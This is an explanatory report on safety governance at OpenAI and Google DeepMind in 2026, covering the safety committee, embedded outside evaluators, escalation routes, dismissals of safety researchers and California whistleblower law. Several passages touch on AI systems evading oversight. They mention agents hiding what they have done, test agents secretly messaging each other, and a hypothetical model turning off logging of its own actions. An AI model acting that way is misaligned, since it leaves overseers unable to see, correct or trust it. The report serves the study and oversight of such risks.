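Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. After leaving in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten its developers.

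Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that the figures were subjective.

He argues, first, that AI may soon automate AI research, and that each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He thinks algorithmic progress within six months of full automation could exceed that of the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Second, he argues that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He saw recent incidents as evidence that this risk is more than theoretical.

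Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He listed better safeguards, slower development where necessary, and openness about the evidence among the things a developer can do alone. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC publishes no decisions, so it is difficult to judge by that standard.

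If nobody has left since the last full list, the committee now has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano. Before Christiano joined, Kolter was the only machine learning specialist. Having a second should make it harder for anyone briefing the committee to gloss over a weak test, especially since Christiano has spent years working on the kind of failure that OpenAI's monitors are supposed to catch.

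Even expert committee members have limited time for this work. Kolter runs a university department, and D'Angelo was running the question-and-answer site Quora when OpenAI named him to the committee. OpenAI, by contrast, has whole teams preparing each release. Calvin's optimism depended partly on whether the SSC could hire its own staff. With a few analysts, the committee could check raw results and commission its own tests.

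The members' other roles are a further difficulty. According to O'Brien, the SSC had four members in 2025, and the three besides Kolter also sat on the OpenAI board, apparently meaning the for-profit's board. If those three stopped a launch as Foundation directors, they would then have to answer for the lost revenue as directors of the company. The overlap also helps them, because they hear about commercial plans early and don't have to persuade a separate board. The agreements also specify which duty comes first, and directors of a nonprofit have legal duties to its mission, which a state attorney general can enforce. But it's hard to know how well these protections work until the members have to make an expensive decision.

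### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

One way around the committee's dependence on management is to let outsiders investigate directly. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised a similar scheme, Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot.

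The July break-in involving Hugging Face supports the case for such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A committee that reviews finished models could not have caught it either.

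The four assignments differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will work inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, said looks a lot like contract work.

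The likeliest disputes are about what the assessors may publish. OpenAI's announcement includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution, and Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, cover two kinds of disagreement:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.
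- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI can therefore keep some evidence out of the reports, but Apollo can tell readers that something is missing. Outsiders get less from the SSC, which publishes neither its findings nor a note of what it has left out.

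Critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought the limits on talking to employees were a real loss, because employees tell assessors what they are missing.

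OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations looks like the most damaging. McCauley learned of the India test from an employee, and under Apollo's terms a similar employee would have to accept that OpenAI would find out about the contact.

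## What the councils change for safety researchers

Few safety researchers will brief a director or talk to an outside assessor. Their findings go through managers and reviewers, any of whom can soften a finding or leave it out, before reaching the people who decide on a launch.

### How a finding travels upwards

At OpenAI, the main review body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. It checks whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and can recommend anything from approving the release to running more tests or adding protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives can approve or reject that advice, and the SSC oversees their decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a researcher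 has a way to check whether a finding reached the group.

Before that, the finding goes through managers. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Chen and the critics are probably both right. A researcher who works alongside the developers can get a flaw fixed long before a reviewer sees the model. But if the developers don't want to fix it, the complaint goes to a manager who is also responsible for the research.

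Even a warning that reaches executives may not change much. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that slower testing would delay the releases. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by the House Democrats, who cited the New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees already had the access to decision-makers that a council is supposed to provide.

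According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents in separate test environments were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. A better route to OpenAI's board would not have helped the team, because they did not know they had anything to report.

Staff who go straight to the directors may be disciplined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). This is his own account, and the events it describes predate the SSC. The committee now meets representatives of the safety teams, though it is unclear who chooses them. OpenAI told Axios that by 2024 it also had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

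Less is known about the routes at Google DeepMind, whose framework mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. The most detailed account comes from Alex Turner, a researcher who left in June 2026 over a Google contract with the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his testimony to the New York City Council that he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. According to Turner, Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, "who never finished evaluating it", and Google signed the contract in the meantime. This case concerns a contract rather than a model release, and Dafoe and Larter may remember it differently. Still, Turner was able to reach the chief executive, but there seems to have been no rule that Google had to answer him before it signed.

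### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose a researcher discovers, a week before a release, that a new model sometimes turns off logging of its own actions when a task is running late. The standard tests missed this, and the team has already written up its results. The table shows how each company would handle the finding, as far as its published rules cover it.

| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
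| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher reports it | To a manager, or as an "employee escalation" under the incident response plan | Presumably to a manager. Not public: how escalation works |
| Specialists judge it | Safety teams under Saachi Jain | Staff reassess the remaining risk and revise the safety case, if the fault bears on a critical level |
| Reviewers advise | The Safety Advisory Group. Not public: whether the researcher can attend | Perhaps the RSC or ASC. Not public: whether either hears of it |
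| Someone decides | Executives | The Launch Review forum or another "governance function". Not public: who sits on it |
| The board can step in | The SSC can delay the release. Not public: how soon it hears of a late fault | Not public: whether Alphabet's board hears of it |

A lot depends on how the first few people to review a fault classify it. At OpenAI, staff triage each report to decide whether it counts as a safety incident, and a fault that has harmed nobody might not count. At Google DeepMind, a fault that doesn't clearly belong to one of the framework's risk areas might never enter the safety case. At either company, the researcher could be told, sincerely, that the fault is an ordinary bug for the engineers.

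Researchers may also have too little time to test a fault they find shortly before launch. If proper tests would take three weeks, someone has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to postpone the launch. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, gave the Safety Advisory Group a fast-track process for emergencies (OpenAI), but it is unclear whether such a fault would qualify. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, which may or may not keep this process.

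The burden of proof matters a great deal at that point. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a 2025 company post for implying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). A researcher with one week to study an intermittent fault won't have overwhelming evidence. If the team must instead show that the model is safe, the same uncertainty counts in favour of waiting.

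### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

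In both accounts, each subject has its own leader, but the accounts differ on whether a team still exists around those leaders. The change may have been more gradual than the headline suggested, since an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work in 2025 as spread across several teams.

The question matters because some dangers span subjects. An agent that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might stay below the threshold for each, yet use its hacking skills to steal computing power for its research. A single team can assign someone to look for such combinations. With separate leaders, Jain may be the first person to see all the results, followed by the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also describes the results as coming together with Jain, who has many other responsibilities. So a researcher whose finding concerns two subjects should ask who is responsible for both.

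### Who decides what researchers may publish

Publication lets people outside the company check a finding. It also gives researchers some influence, since executives find it harder to ignore a problem that other scientists are discussing.

Public accounts don't make clear which body gives papers final approval at either company. The RSC's remit includes research, but that doesn't mean it approves papers, and nothing links it or the ASC to the restrictions that emerged in 2025. In April of that year the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini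 look worse than rival models.

A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes were meant to help researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending time on papers the company would never approve. The laboratory was still publishing hundreds of papers a year. Protecting a commercial advantage is a normal reason for delay, and a six-month delay does little harm for most papers. A paper that shows a weakness in Gemini is different, because users face the weakness in the meantime. The model can also be replaced before the embargo ends.

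Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If so, the relevant reviewers were not a safety council. Brundage gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits in industry were reasonable, but the constraints had become too much for him.

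Even an OpenAI director could run into trouble over a paper. In October 2023 Helen Toner and two co-authors at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, on how companies and governments can signal that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* compared the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have prompted with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude. According to a New York Times report that November, Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticized OpenAI while regulators were investigating the company, and told colleagues that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper.

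Altman had a point, because outsiders may read a director's words as the company's own view. But Toner has said that he then tried to push her off the board by lying to other directors, which is much more serious than a complaint. OpenAI's management can fire a researcher, which it could not do to Toner.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three believed that OpenAI had used pretexts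 to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

They gave their own accounts in a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*):

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak later said that OpenAI had given the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him.
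- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. This meant talking to outsiders, and Balesni said that board members and top executives knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.

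Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly looked at their personal phones and saw that they had set Signal to delete their messages with Ryan Greenblatt automatically. Greenblatt worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research at the time. People use disappearing messages for privacy as well as concealment, and the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. But the setting makes that claim harder to check, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

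The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were being developed while it was under way, and that colleagues now had to guess what was allowed. A researcher who can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them. One of their fears has not come true so far, because OpenAI went ahead with embedded assessors, including METR, in November, although on terms that restrict contact with employees.

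The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They asked for a reply by 13 November. The letter put political pressure on OpenAI, but the company did not have to reply.

OpenAI lost another safety employee at about the same time. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Outsiders get much of what they know about OpenAI's models from those reports, so the complaint is worrying, though even a broken culture would not show that any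 particular report was wrong.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

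The protection depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list outside evaluators or friends at other research groups. Balesni's conversations with OpenAI's executives might qualify if they concerned a danger the law covers, but conversations with Greenblatt probably would not.

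SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives safety staff a route to the board that doesn't depend on their managers' goodwill, but quarterly sharing is far too slow for a fault found a week before launch. Google DeepMind's many employees in London may have to rely on British law instead.

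### Oversight or bureaucracy

The case for councils is that they give concerns a formal hearing. At OpenAI, a researcher's result can become part of a recommendation that executives have to accept or reject, and anyone who rejects it knows the SSC may ask why. Without such a procedure, a proposal can sit with someone who intends to read it but hasn't, as Turner's 25 pages did. A council also means that a junior researcher doesn't have to confront the head of a product alone.

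Sceptics think a company can give safety researchers a hearing instead of making a decision. Staff who have made their case to a review group may feel they have done their duty, and executives can tell the public that experts reviewed the model without mentioning what the experts advised. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) argues that a company policing itself shares what it wants and hides the rest. It says OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators but dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Two of its three writers help AI whistleblowers.

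Formal standing has not always brought safety teams resources. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Reviews also take time. Safety researchers who are preparing papers for committees have less time for experiments, and the complaints about publication at Google DeepMind were partly about bureaucracy. Whether this time is well spent depends on whether reviewers ever change a launch. Neither company publishes what its reviewers advised, so employees are better placed than outsiders to judge.

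### Staying or leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He argued that safety work inside them was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and was inviting readers to join such efforts.

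Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, so moving to a more careful company would not solve the problem. Researchers who move to an evaluator may keep some access, since METR now has people working inside OpenAI, though they see less than employees do.

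Some people with little reason to flatter OpenAI support the case for staying. Korbak and others urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", because those who work on safety see risks before anyone else. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which outsiders could not have organised. If the most worried researchers leave, the review groups will hear mostly from people who are comfortable with the company's pace.

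How much good a safety researcher does by staying at the company depends largely on the job. A researcher who can inspect a training run and get it stopped has influence that would be hard to match from outside. If nobody acts on a researcher's reports, though, that person may do more good at an evaluator or a regulator, and staying adds to the company's reputation for safety.

### Questions to ask before joining

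A candidate will learn more by asking for a recent example than by asking about policy. If the interviewer can't discuss one, the candidate can ask to speak privately with someone who has left the team.

- When did a safety finding last delay or change a release, and who made that decision?
- Who can edit a researcher's write-up before the review group reads it, and does the researcher see the final version?
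- Can a researcher who disagrees with a recommendation have the disagreement recorded and sent to the board?
- Which office clears papers, how long does it take, and can it refuse one because it makes the company's model look bad?
- Which outside organisations may staff talk to, about what, and are those rules in writing?
- Does this job count as a protected one under SB 53, and who reads reports to the anonymous channel?
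- What happened to the last person on the team who objected to a launch?
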